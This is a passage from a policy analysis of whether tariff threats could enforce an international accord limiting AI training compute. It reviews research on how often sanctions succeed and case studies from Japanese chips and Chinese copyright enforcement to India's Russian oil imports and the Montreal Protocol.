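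Meters built into the chips would take longer to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have them. A state that refuses inspectors might accept meters, because they could reveal less than a visit. If it refuses both, the sender can rely only on satellites, chip records, intelligence and released models.

Combining these sources helps only if the sender chooses carefully how many alarms should trigger a surcharge. Suppose each of three independent sources has a 30% chance of detecting a cheat and a 10% chance of falsely flagging an honest state. If one alarm is enough, the sender catches 66% of cheats but penalises 27% of honest states. If it requires two, it catches only 22% of cheats and penalises about 3% of honest states. In practice the sources are not fully independent, since a satellite image of a suspicious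 building may prompt an agency to look for informants there.

### Duties that outsiders could check

In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many inspections a nuclear test ban would need. War on the Rocks describes each side's number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive checks. An AI accord without inspectors could make the same compromise by attaching tariffs only to duties that outsiders can check.

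Joining the accord and filing reports on time already meet that test. A surcharge could also enforce a duty to declare large data centres. The duty would work best if it covered every data centre above 10 MW, whatever its use. Capacity estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, so the surcharge might apply only to undeclared sites that appear to draw at least 20 MW. A state that had made an honest mistake could end the surcharge by declaring the site.

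Some proposals also limit how fast a cluster can compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list one that would prohibit clusters above 10^19 operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s, which is also the smallest size that outsiders can reliably find by satellite. Outsiders could check this limit more easily than a cap on training, because merely owning a larger cluster would breach it. But the limit would also ban the biggest data centres that serve ordinary customers. If the accord exempted those, the sender would again have to know what the chips were doing.

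Chip records are good enough to justify asking a country to explain a discrepancy. If a country appears to have bought 200,000 more chips than it declared, the accord's members could give it 90 days to explain and then apply a small surcharge. This would work mainly for imported chips, and the rate should stay low because lost, resold and broken chips can produce the same discrepancy.

The cap on training compute is the hardest duty to enforce from outside. A country could impose a tariff if a company announced a training run above the cap, or if a leak included records that other governments could check. Without such evidence, the country would be guessing whether the cap had been exceeded.

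## How often threatened and imposed sanctions have worked

After a sender detects a breach, it still has to make the target back down. Researchers' estimates of how often economic pressure achieves this range from 4% to 56% of cases. The researchers disagree mostly about what counts as a success and which cases to include.

These counts cover many kinds of economic penalty, such as embargoes, aid cuts, asset freezes and tariffs. The most recent count ends in 2005, so none includes the American tariff threats of 2025 and 2026.

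### From 34% to 4%

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases from the First World War to 2000. Some cases had several targets or phases, so it scores 204 episodes. It rates each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sender achieved its goal and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, and counts the episode as a success if the two ratings multiply to 9 or more. By this rule, sanctions succeeded in 70 episodes, or 34%.

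An episode must score at least 9 to count as a success. One in which the sender got everything it wanted (4) but sanctions made only a minor contribution (2) scores 8 and counts as a failure. An episode counts as a success, with a score of 9, if the sender got part of what it wanted (3) and sanctions made a modest contribution (3). The success rate would have been 54% if Hufbauer and colleagues had asked only whether the sender got its way.

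*International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that both supporters and critics of sanctions cite the study. The study's harshest critic, the political scientist Robert Pape, re-examined its 1990 edition, which reported 40 successes in 115 cases, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat came before the concession, and no other explanation was more credible. Five cases met these criteria, about 4% of the total.

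Of the other 35 cases, Pape attributed 18 to military force, including coups and assassinations. In eight, the target made no meaningful concession. Six were trade disputes, which Pape did not count as sanctions, and three were unclear.

Some of these corrections are hard to dispute. The 1990 edition credited sanctions with making Greece back down in 1925, although the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and sent warships instead. The Rhodesia case is more debatable. Britain and the United Nations imposed sanctions in 1965, and white minority rule ended in 1979. Pape credits the guerrilla war, because the economy had coped with sanctions for ten years before the fighting intensified. But governments often apply several kinds of pressure together, and sanctions will rarely get credit if only the single most credible cause counts.

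Kimberly Elliott, who co-wrote the study, replied in 1998 that it had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it, according to the summary of the exchange in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The 34% and the 4% therefore measure different things. Pape's question is closer to the one about AI, because a tariff that replaces inspectors would have to bring about most of the compliance itself. But Pape excluded trade disputes, the cases in which governments used tariff threats most routinely.

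### How one set of cases gives 27% or 56%

The largest of these counts, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014). Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened to in the other 567. Nearly half the cases are purely trade disputes.

The target gave in, wholly or partly, in 384 cases, or 27% of the total. Another 388 cases were still running or had an unknown outcome, and excluding them raises the success rate to 37.5%. If negotiated settlements also count as successes, the number rises to 576, or 56% of the cases with a known outcome.

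Suppose the United States threatens a surcharge unless a country reports every training run above 10^22 FLOP. After bargaining, the country agrees to report only runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the United States cuts an existing tariff in return. A researcher might record this as a negotiated settlement, which counts as a success under the broader definition but not the stricter one. Neither definition depends on whether the reports would cover the training runs that worried the United States.

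### Section 301, the closest match to a tariff threat

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the government to retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. A case usually begins with a complaint from an American company or industry. Officials then negotiate with the foreign government, and if the talks fail, they can restrict imports from that country, for instance by raising duties.

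Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Elliott published a study of 72 of these cases in 1994. In *Determinants and Effectiveness of "Aggressively Unilateral" U.S. Trade Actions*, Elliott and Richardson (1997) extended it to 87 cases, the last of which ended in 1995. They classed 42 as failures of various degrees, which leaves 45 successes, or 52%.

| Study | Period | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
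|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 1914–2000 | 204 | The sender at least partly achieved its goal, and sanctions made at least a modest contribution | 34% |
| Pape | 1914–1990 | 115 | The target made a significant concession, and nothing else explains it better | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict definition | 1945–2005 | 1,024 with a known outcome | The target gave in wholly or partly | 37.5% |
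| Morgan and colleagues, broad definition | 1945–2005 | 1,024 with a known outcome | The target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 56% |
| Elliott and Richardson | 1975–1995 | 87 | The target at least partly met the American demand | 52% |

### A concession is not lasting compliance

Morgan and colleagues treat a case as over once the target has changed its behaviour to the sender's satisfaction, and their coding manual has no variable for whether the change lasted. Hufbauer and colleagues likewise score how far the sender achieved its goal, but not how long the target complied.

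The Section 301 study comes closest to measuring compliance, because Elliott and Richardson used the US trade representative's follow-up reports to check whether governments had done what they promised. They classed one agreement with Brazil as only nominally successful because Brazil's congress missed the deadlines for passing the promised laws. They gave the same rating to an agreement with South Korea on film distribution because the dispute recurred.

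Both governments failed in ways that American companies could see. If a government had quietly resumed an old practice and nobody had complained, the case would probably still have been counted as a success. The 52% therefore measures how often governments started complying, whereas an AI accord would need them to keep complying for years, including when nobody was watching.

### Why imposed sanctions are the hard cases

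Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would rather concede than endure them has good reason to concede as soon as it believes the threat. Targets that hold out until sanctions are imposed tend to be those that care most about the disputed policy. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, therefore argues that researchers who study only imposed sanctions miss most of the successes. In the 1990 edition of their study, Hufbauer and colleagues included only five cases that ended at the threat stage, and they scored four of those as complete successes.

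If both governments knew exactly how much the other would endure, and could divide the disputed issue as they liked, neither would need to impose sanctions. The sender would threaten only targets that were going to yield. In a model by Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou, which Drezner discusses, the sender does not know how determined the target is, and the target does not know whether the sender will carry out its threat. Some targets then hold out and some senders impose sanctions, but concessions still come mainly at the threat stage.

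Suppose a sender threatens 100 governments with a surcharge, and 40 give in immediately. The sender backs down against 30 of the others and imposes the surcharge on the remaining 30. Six of those had thought the sender was bluffing and now give in. The success rate is 20% (6 of 30) if a researcher counts only imposed surcharges, but 46% (46 of 100) if they count every threat.

Drezner tested the idea on 195 American cases involving trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules. Targets made significant concessions in 67% of the cases that ended at the threat stage, compared with 42% of those in which the United States imposed sanctions. In the environmental cases, the rates were 92% and 53%. In the Section 301 cases, they were 56% and 33%. With only 15 imposed sanctions in that group, the difference fell just short of statistical significance, even at a lenient threshold.

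The 56% leaves out targets that ignored the threat and then faced sanctions, so it is not the chance that a tariff threat will work. Drezner's table covers 86 Section 301 cases, of which 40 produced a significant concession before any sanctions. If all 86 began with at least an implicit threat, the threat alone succeeded in 47% of them. Another five targets conceded after the United States imposed sanctions.

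The larger dataset shows a similar but smaller advantage for threats. By Morgan and colleagues' broad definition, 262 of the 567 cases in which sanctions were not imposed succeeded (46%), compared with 314 of the 845 in which they were (37%). Cases with unknown outcomes are counted as failures.

### Why the record may also flatter threats

Drezner notes that a government may consider sanctions but drop the idea because it expects them to fail. Such cases leave little trace, so the recorded threats may be the ones that were more likely to succeed.

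Elliott and Richardson compare sanctions cases to lawsuits. A plaintiff with a weak case tends not to sue, and a defendant with a weak case tends to settle early, so the disputes that go ahead are often those either side could win. They therefore find a success rate of about half unsurprising. A weak tool used on easy targets could succeed as often as a strong tool used on difficult ones.

A scheduled tariff would apply automatically, even to rivals that the sender would normally have left alone. The average success rate in disputes that governments chose to start may therefore overstate how often such a tariff would work.

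But the datasets also miss some of the successes a scheduled tariff might have. A state may refrain from a breach because it expects sanctions, without anyone having to threaten it specifically. Morgan and colleagues deliberately leave such states out. For example, some American laws threaten sanctions against any country found to be spreading nuclear weapons or trafficking drugs, but a country that was complying when the law passed enters the dataset only if it later breaks the rule. They explain that counting every complying country as a success would vastly overstate how well threats work, since most of these countries were never likely to do what the law forbids.

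This rule is sensible, but a conditional tariff would be a standing threat of the same kind. If it persuaded a government to abandon plans for a secret training run, a dataset built this way would not include that success. The published rates mostly show how often pressure reversed something a government was already doing, so they are weaker evidence of how often a penalty announced in advance would stop a government from starting.

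### What successful cases have in common

Sanctions succeed more often when the demand is smaller. Hufbauer and colleagues found that they succeeded in 51% of cases seeking modest changes, such as freeing a political prisoner. The rate was 31% for attempts to weaken a country's military potential and 30% for other major policy changes, a category that includes giving up territory.

Friendly governments also gave in more often than hostile ones. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases where prior relations were cordial, 33% where they were neutral and 19% where they were antagonistic. Seven of the nine successes against antagonistic targets also involved military force or the threat of it, so economic pressure alone succeeded even less often.

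Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that a target concedes less when it expects frequent conflict with the sender, because a concession now might weaken its position in the next dispute. An ally has less reason to worry about that.

Sanctions that cost the target more have a better record. Excluding the extreme case of Iraq in the 1990s, sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income in Hufbauer and colleagues' successful episodes and 1.6% in the failures. When the sender wanted a major policy change, the averages were 5.5% in the successes and 0.7% in the failures. However, nine of the 40 successes in the 1990 edition cost the target little or nothing, so these averages are not minimum requirements. This may happen when a government cares little about the issue or gives in before the sanctions begin.

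The evidence is less consistent on whether sanctions work better when countries act together. Morgan and colleagues found that 51% of sanctions by several countries succeeded, against 31% of those by a single country. Hufbauer and colleagues found no difference in average international cooperation between successful and failed sanctions overall, but when the demand was large, the successes had more cooperation. They suggest that a country can manage without allies when its demand is small.

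Many factors could influence whether sanctions work, so researchers can get different results depending on which ones they include. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested every combination of 18 factors, which required 262,143 statistical models. It used an earlier version of Morgan and colleagues' dataset, covering 1971 to 2000. Only two factors were consistently associated with success for both threats and imposed sanctions: a major or severe cost to the target, and the involvement of an international institution.

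The number of countries imposing sanctions had no systematic effect in these tests. Alliances and rivalries had none either, which casts some doubt on the finding about friends and adversaries. The result for institutions is moderately encouraging for an AI accord backed by an organisation. But it is only a correlation, and governments may find it easier to win institutional backing when their case is already strong.

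Elliott and Richardson found that Section 301 cases succeeded more often when exports to the United States made up a larger share of the target's economy. Cases about barriers to goods at the border also succeeded far more often than cases about services or domestic practices. An AI accord would mostly concern what happens inside a country, so the less successful group is probably the better comparison.

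They found no evidence that explicit public threats helped, even when officials published lists of the goods they might hit. This does not contradict Drezner, because retaliation was possible in every Section 301 case, whether or not officials had publicly threatened it. Officials may also have saved public threats for the most stubborn governments, which would make the threats look less effective than they were. Still, the result does not support the idea that announcing a tariff publicly is enough to make it persuasive.

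Even together, these factors predict individual outcomes poorly. The statistical models in Hufbauer and colleagues' book account for at most about a quarter of the variation between successes and failures.

### What the averages imply for a rival that trains in secret

Hufbauer and colleagues warn governments not to expect sanctions to work as well against very large targets that are strong, stable, hostile and autocratic. An American tariff on China would face most of those difficulties. In the Hufbauer data, the typical country imposing sanctions had an economy about 105 times the size of the target's, so there were few cases involving economies of similar size to study.

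In the successful cases, sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of national income. China's economy produced about $19 trillion in 2024, so a comparable loss would be more than $600 billion a year. The United States imported only about $440 billion of Chinese goods that year. Even an American tariff that stopped this trade completely could not directly inflict such a loss. However, a small demand might need much less pressure.

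The type of obligation also affects which evidence is relevant. Pape would exclude the Section 301 record, because a government in a trade dispute chooses whichever option makes it richer. Drezner replies that asking a state to rewrite its domestic laws is a political demand too. His comparison seems reasonable for an obligation to file compute reports, which a government can meet by passing a regulation and collecting figures from companies. A cap that might leave a country behind a military rival looks more like the demands Pape had in mind. Hufbauer and colleagues found that even modest demands on antagonistic targets succeeded only 13% of the time, and that demands for other major policy changes never did, though there were few cases of either kind.

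None of these rates accounts for the chance that a breach stays hidden, because a case enters the datasets only after the sender has objected to something or the target has broken a law that the sender was monitoring. The datasets can help estimate whether a target will give in once accused, but not how likely the sender is to discover a secret training run or accuse an innocent state. If the sender detects 30% of secret runs (the invented rate used earlier) and a rival gives in to 19% of correct accusations, only about 6% of secret runs would end in a concession.

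Elliott and Richardson found little difference in outcomes between cases about taxes and subsidies and cases about less transparent regulations, so pressure can change a practice even when it is somewhat hard to see. But in most Section 301 cases, an American company had noticed that it was losing business and complained to the government. A secret training run may not take business from any foreign company, so nobody abroad may have a reason to complain.

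## Tariff-backed agreements that had no inspector

Five cases show in more detail than the averages what happens after a government makes a promise under the threat of a tariff. In all five, the United States threatened the tariff and had no right to send inspectors to check the conduct it objected to. None of the cases concerns AI, and they differ in how much outsiders could see.

### Japanese chips, 1986 to 1996

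By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies dominated the market for memory chips, and American chipmakers accused them of dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices. In September 1986 the two governments signed an agreement to stop it. The American companies also wanted to sell more in Japan, where foreign chipmakers had only about 9% of the market. In a confidential side letter, the Japanese government recognised that the American industry expected the foreign share to rise to slightly above 20% within five years, and said it considered this possible and would welcome it.

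American officials read the letter as a commitment to a 20% share. Japanese officials replied that they had only acknowledged someone else's expectation, and that a government could not promise what private companies would buy. Because the letter was secret, outsiders could not check either reading against the text. An AI accord in which the parties merely "expect" large training runs to stop would be open to the same dispute.

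The results were fairly easy to observe. Chip buyers in other Asian countries knew what prices Japanese sellers were offering, and an industry body compiled sales figures for each region. But the governments still disagreed about how to calculate the foreign share, such as how to treat chips that a foreign company made in Japan for its own use. Their next agreement, in 1991, included two formulas for that share.

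In March 1987, President Reagan announced that Japan had kept neither promise. The following month, the United States put 100% duties on about $300 million worth of Japanese computers, television sets and power tools. It exempted chips because American computer makers needed them. Officials assigned $135 million of the total to dumping and $165 million to the closed Japanese market.

Japan's trade ministry pressed chipmakers to cut production, and export prices rose. Reagan lifted the duties imposed over dumping in two steps, in June and November 1987. The rest stayed in force until 1991, when the foreign share of Japan's chip market was about 14%. The 1991 agreement openly mentioned a share of more than 20% by the end of 1992 but described the figure as not a guarantee, a ceiling or a floor. The foreign share reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992 and passed 25% by the mid-1990s.

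The pressure probably helped, since the Japanese government urged large electronics companies to buy foreign chips. But Japanese manufacturers were also building more personal computers with American processors, and Korean memory chips counted as foreign too. The sender can tell from a market share whether it got the result it wanted, but not how much the target government contributed.

### Chinese copyright enforcement, 1992 to 1996

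China signed three intellectual property agreements with the United States in less than five years. In January 1992 it promised to strengthen its patent and copyright laws and join the main international copyright convention. In February 1995 it promised to enforce those laws through raids, customs checks and action against factories that made pirated compact discs. It made further promises about the factories in June 1996.

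Washington could check the legal promises by reading the new laws. Enforcement was much harder to observe because it depended on local officials across China, some of whom had an interest in the businesses they were supposed to close. American record and software companies hired investigators and bought pirated copies in shops. This showed that piracy continued, but not how hard the authorities were trying to stop it. China also agreed to supply figures on its enforcement, but a count of raids does not show how many factories reopened.

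Each agreement came just before a tariff was due to begin. The United States threatened tariffs on up to $1.5 billion of Chinese goods in 1992, about $1.1 billion in 1995 and about $2 billion in 1996. The last two agreements came on the day the tariffs were to begin. None of the three tariffs took effect.

China kept the promises that were easiest to see. It joined the copyright convention in 1992 and amended its patent law. By the 1996 settlement it had closed 15 disc factories. Its exports of pirated discs fell afterwards, although some production moved to Hong Kong and Macau.

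Copying inside China continued. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group with an interest in high figures, estimated that 96% of the business software installed in China was pirated in 1996 and 92% in 2001. The United States took China to the World Trade Organization over its enforcement of intellectual property rights in 2007, and cited intellectual property again when it imposed tariffs in 2018.

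The threats therefore produced signatures, laws and some factory closures, but much less change in what local officials did every day. The same could happen with an AI accord if a government passed a licensing law for large training runs but did not enforce it against favoured companies. But passing a law was also much easier for Beijing than policing thousands of markets, so we cannot tell from this case alone whether enforcement failed because outsiders could not see it or because it was hard to carry out.

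### The Phase One purchases, 2020 and 2021

In the Phase One agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have bought at 2017 levels. The agreement set targets for farm goods, energy, manufactured goods and services. It used the two countries' official trade data to measure purchases, so anyone could check whether China kept its promise.

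The agreement also gave each government a way to enforce the promises without an outside judge. A complaint would pass from officials to ministers. If they could not settle it, the complaining government could impose a proportionate penalty, such as a tariff. The other government could not retaliate against a penalty imposed in good faith, but it could leave the agreement. Meanwhile, the United States kept most of its existing tariffs on China and halved one set from 15% to 7.5%.

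Chad Bown, a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, used trade data to track China's purchases against the targets. He found that China bought about $289 billion of the roughly $502 billion it had committed to buy, or 57%. It bought 83% of the promised farm goods, 59% of the manufactured goods, 52% of the services and 37% of the energy. The total fell short of the 2017 baseline, so, in Bown's summary, China bought none of the extra $200 billion.

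Some of the shortfall had causes outside Beijing's control. The pandemic stopped most tourism and study abroad, which count as service exports, and Boeing was delivering few aircraft because regulators had grounded the 737 MAX. The targets were also very ambitious. China carried out many of the agreement's less prominent promises, such as approving more American meat plants for export, but it indisputably missed the purchase targets by a wide margin.

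Yet the Biden administration imposed no additional tariff for the shortfall. It left the existing tariffs in place and raised some of them in 2024 for other reasons. The US trade representative did not open an investigation into China's compliance until October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended.

Published statistics exposed the breach every month, so p in the deterrence condition was close to 1. But the sender did not act, so q was close to 0 and the target had little reason to fear exposure. A compute report that anyone could check against chip sales could fail to deter breaches for the same reason.

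### Fentanyl, 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on China, Canada and Mexico for failing to stop the flow of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. The orders on Canada and Mexico also cited illegal migration. No single agreement set out what the three countries had to do. The president would decide when each country had taken adequate steps, and none of the orders set a target for the quantity of drugs.

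Fentanyl production and smuggling were hard to detect. The drug is so potent that a year's supply for a city fits in a car boot, and the chemicals used to make it also have lawful uses. Officials therefore relied on proxies, mostly border seizures and overdose deaths, which are both hard to interpret.

If seizures rise, smugglers may be sending more, or customs officers may be finding a larger share. American officers seized about 21,900 pounds of fentanyl in the 2024 fiscal year, and seizures fell by nearly half in 2025. Supporters of the tariffs could credit Mexico with reducing the supply, but smugglers may instead have found better routes. Officers seized only about 43 pounds of the 2024 total at the Canadian border, and Canada argued that the tariff on its goods could have little to do with fentanyl.

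Overdose deaths are a better measure of harm, but they are a poor measure of a foreign government's effort because they depend on treatment, the supply of naloxone (which reverses opioid overdoses) and the number of people who use opioids, as well as on smuggling. Annual overdose deaths in the United States fell by about a quarter in 2024, before the tariffs existed.

The rates changed repeatedly:

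- **China** faced a surcharge of 10% in February 2025 and 20% in March. Trump cut it back to 10% in November, after Beijing promised to restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl.
- **Mexico** won a month's delay by promising to send 10,000 National Guard troops to the border. The 25% surcharge then began in March, but goods that met the rules of the North American trade agreement were soon exempt.
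- **Canada** won the same delay and later the same exemption. It had announced a border plan and agreed to appoint a "fentanyl czar". Its surcharge rose from 25% to 35% in August.

All three governments responded with measures that an American official could see, such as troops, an appointment or a list of controlled chemicals. It is much harder to tell whether those measures reduced the amount of fentanyl leaving their territory. The surcharges ended in February 2026 because the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind them did not authorise tariffs, so this episode offers little evidence on whether the cooperation would have lasted under continued pressure.

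Secret AI training resembles this case in some ways. A sender might respond to suspected training runs by demanding new agencies, new laws and published lists, since it can observe those. It might also misread its own data, because finding more undeclared data centres could mean more cheating or just better satellite analysis.

### India and Russian oil, 2025 and 2026

The surcharge on India is the closest of the five to a conditional tariff whose trigger outsiders could monitor. Trump imposed it on 6 August 2025 through the White House executive order *Addressing Threats to the United States*. The order placed an additional 25% duty on most Indian goods, starting 21 days later, on the ground that India was directly or indirectly importing Russian oil. Indirect imports included oil bought through middlemen or third countries if officials could reasonably trace it to Russia.

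The order did not state how far India had to cut its oil purchases to escape the surcharge. Trump could change the rate if India took "significant steps" and aligned itself sufficiently with the United States on security, foreign policy and economic matters. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that he first threatened the penalty in late July, after trade talks with India reached an impasse. Washington may therefore have wanted a trade deal as well as a change in India's oil imports.

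On 6 February 2026, Trump issued a second order, the White House's *Modifying Duties to Address Threats to the United States*, which removed the surcharge from the following day. He stated that India had committed to stop importing Russian oil directly or indirectly. He also cited a ten-year framework for defence cooperation and India's plans to buy American energy. At about the same time, a trade framework cut a separate American tariff on Indian goods from 25% to 18%, according to IANS's *Trump waives Russia oil tariffs under Graham Act, bringing relief to India* (2026).

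The February order told the commerce secretary to monitor whether India resumed importing Russian oil. If it did, the secretary of state would consult other officials and recommend whether the president should act, possibly by restoring the 25% surcharge. This was weaker than a snapback, because the surcharge would return only after a finding, a recommendation and a new presidential decision. The order set no deadline for any of these steps and did not specify how much oil India would have to import to count as resuming.

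### What India bought

Oil tankers are large, and commercial trackers follow them using radio signals, port records and satellite images. Some owners try to hide what their ships are doing. Wickenden and Levi (2026), of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), counted 46 tankers in the Russian fossil fuel trade sailing under false flags at the end of July 2026, but could still estimate how much Russian crude individual Indian ports and refineries had received.

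India cut its purchases of Russian crude while the surcharge was in force, but had not stopped buying when Trump lifted it. Imports fell by 29% in December 2025, to their lowest level since Western countries introduced a price cap on Russian oil three years earlier, according to Raghunandan, Katinas and Wickenden (2026), also for CREA. CREA's *January 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) reports that they fell by another 12% in January, although India's total crude imports rose.

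US sanctions are a strong alternative explanation for the decline in India's imports of Russian oil. In October 2025 the United States froze the assets of Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil producers, and barred Americans from dealing with them (Gibson Dunn, *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update*, 2026). The Jamnagar refinery led the decline, cutting its Russian imports by about half in December and pausing them in January. All the Russian oil it received in December came from Rosneft, in cargoes bought before the sanctions took effect. The sanctions seem the likelier reason for Jamnagar's cuts because they threatened the refinery's own business, while exporters of other Indian goods bore much of the tariff.

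After this decline, India's imports of Russian crude doubled in March, according to PSU Watch's *India's Russian crude imports double in March, a report says*. They reached an all-time high in June, within five months of the order that recorded India's promise to stop buying Russian crude. They rose slightly again in July, when Wickenden and Levi valued them at €5.5 billion.

It would be unfair to call this simple cheating, because the war with Iran, which began at the end of February, had disrupted oil supplies from the Gulf, and Washington had relaxed its own rules. On 5 March the US Treasury allowed India to take Russian oil already at sea, as The Moscow Times' *U.S. Grants Temporary Waiver* (2026) reports. In April it extended a broader pause on sanctions against Russian oil shipments for 30 days, days after Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had ruled that out, according to the Associated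 Press (2026). The Supreme Court's ruling had also removed the emergency power behind the 25% surcharge, so Trump could no longer restore the surcharge in the same form.

Even estimates of tanker shipments can conflict. The data company Kpler put India's imports of Russian crude at about 2.8 million barrels a day in July, according to IANS's *India's Russian oil imports fall as refiners diversify sourcing* (2026). Preliminary data reported by S&P Global (2026) put Russia's exports to India that month at 994,000 barrels a day, down 58% from June. Part of the gap may arise because a tanker that leaves Russia in one month can arrive in the next, and its final destination may be unclear when it sails. Depending on which figure it chose as a tariff trigger, a government could have found either record trade or a collapse. Phase One avoided some of this trouble by naming its data sources beforehand,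 and an AI accord could do the same for chip counts.

### A second tariff threat against India

Congress then passed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, which Trump signed on 18 September 2026. It required him to impose duties of up to 100% within 30 days on certain countries that bought Russian oil or gas. The duties would apply only to countries that had been among the five largest importers over the previous year and knowingly made new purchases after the 30 days had passed.

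The Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026) notes that the law does not settle whose purchases count as a country's for this trigger. On a narrow reading, only purchases by the government or its agents would count, which might exempt a private refinery. An AI accord would similarly need to settle whether a private company's training of a model above the cap counts as its country's action.

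The law also requires a new list of the five largest importers every 180 days, based on the previous 12 months. A country that bought heavily for nine months and nothing for the last three could still be on the list, so stopping might bring no immediate relief, although officials could lower its tariff rate. Some country will always rank among the top five, however little Russia sells. A fixed limit on purchases would give the target a clearer way to comply.

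Trump set the 100% duty on 16 October, two days before it was due, and waived it in the same order. The waiver has no end date, IANS reports, but the trade representative must keep monitoring purchases. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that India had diversified its supplies but could not change them overnight, according to Hindustan Times' *'India diversified imports, but hard to pivot in one day'* (2026).

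India's imports had already begun to fall. Kpler put them at 1.87 million barrels a day in September, 2.05 million in October and 1.65 million in November, about 40% below July. Indian refiners started cutting back while the bill was still in Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Deferred 100% US tariffs offer only temporary relief to India* (2026). That timing fits the idea that a credible threat works before anyone carries it out, but Kpler's analyst instead pointed to smaller discounts on Russian oil and high freight rates, while supplies from Saudi Arabia and Iraq were recovering.

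The monthly totals are not enough to separate the effect of the threatened duty from commercial causes. The further drop in November, after the waiver, could point to commercial causes, but refiners order oil weeks before it arrives, so they may have arranged some of the November cargoes while the duty still looked likely.

### Did compliance follow observability?

The copyright case best supports the view that governments comply more where compliance is easy to see. Under the same kind of tariff threat from the United States, China changed its published laws much more than its local enforcement. The fentanyl tariffs also produced visible steps, but the effect of those steps on smuggling remained disputed.

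Being able to observe compliance seems to help only if the country threatening tariffs acts on what it sees. Outsiders could follow China's purchases under Phase One and India's oil imports month by month, yet China missed its targets and India returned to Russian oil. Japan's chip sales were no easier to observe, but in that case the United States imposed the duties, lifted part of them when dumping declined, and kept the rest for four years.

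The size of the demand explains the five cases at least as well. A government can easily sign a convention, appoint an official or move some troops. Buying an extra $200 billion of foreign goods is much harder, as is giving up discounted oil during a war in the Gulf. The Japanese market share fits this explanation less well, because the demand was large and Japan eventually met it, but doing so took six years, and changes in the computer industry helped.

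Dependence on the American market mattered too. Japan sent more than a third of its exports to the United States in the mid-1980s, and Canada and Mexico sent about three-quarters or more of theirs in 2024. The United States took only about 17% of China's goods exports in 2020, and China had more ways to retaliate. China bought 47% of Russia's crude exports between December 2022 and December 2025, and India bought 38%, according to Raghunandan and colleagues. Outsiders could track both countries' purchases, but Trump put the 2025 oil surcharge only on India. This suggests that a country enforcing an AI accord with tariffs might punish a middle-sized country for a breach it would overlook in a superpower.

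Whether the target was an ally explains less, since Japan and Canada were both allies, but Japan mostly gave way and Canada retaliated. Support for the demand within the target country may matter more. China's own software and film companies stood to gain from copyright enforcement, and reformers wanted to join the World Trade Organization. In India, exporters wanted the surcharge lifted, but refiners were profiting from cheap Russian crude. Some scientists and officials who fear a dangerous model might support an AI cap, but the leading developers and perhaps the armed forces would oppose it.

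Five cases are too few to separate this many explanations, especially when the same country was the sender every time. None of them clearly tests a demand that was easy to meet but hard to observe. A duty to file a compute report looks most like the easy, visible demands that governments responded to quickly. A strict training cap would be hard both to meet and to observe, and none of the five cases shows a tariff securing lasting compliance with such a demand.

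| Case | What outsiders could observe | Tariff | What the target did | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, chips | Prices and market share | 100% on $300 million of goods | Curbed dumping and bought more foreign chips | Yes, but the share reached 20% late |
| China, copyright | Laws and some factories, but little local enforcement | Threatened three times, never imposed | Changed laws and closed factories | The laws did, but copying continued |
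| China, Phase One | Purchases, through trade data | Existing tariffs stayed, with none added for the shortfall under Biden | Bought 57% of the agreed total | It never met the targets |
| China, Canada and Mexico, fentanyl | Seizures and deaths, both disputed proxies | 10% to 35%, with large exemptions for Canada and Mexico | Announced controls, troops and border plans | Unclear |
| India, Russian oil | Tanker cargoes | 25%, lifted in February 2026 | Cut imports and promised to stop | No, imports reached a record by June |

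## Trade penalties in treaties with a monitoring body

The United States decided for itself whether Japan, China and India had kept their promises. Other trade penalties are based on findings by a treaty committee, an arbitration panel or a network of scientific instruments. Such a monitor can find breaches, which raises p, and clear states that have complied, which lowers f. It can also certify that an offender has corrected its breach, so that the sender knows when to lift the penalty. But governments still have to impose the penalty, so q can be close to zero even with an excellent monitor.

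### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and electronics factories. Members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting these CFCs to them in 1993. They also had to ban imports of listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

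The treaty left open a further ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Technical experts advised against it in 1993 because traces of CFCs were expensive to detect in some goods and undetectable in others. The members dropped the idea. Trager and colleagues' proposed import ban on products embodying AI would face the same difficulty.

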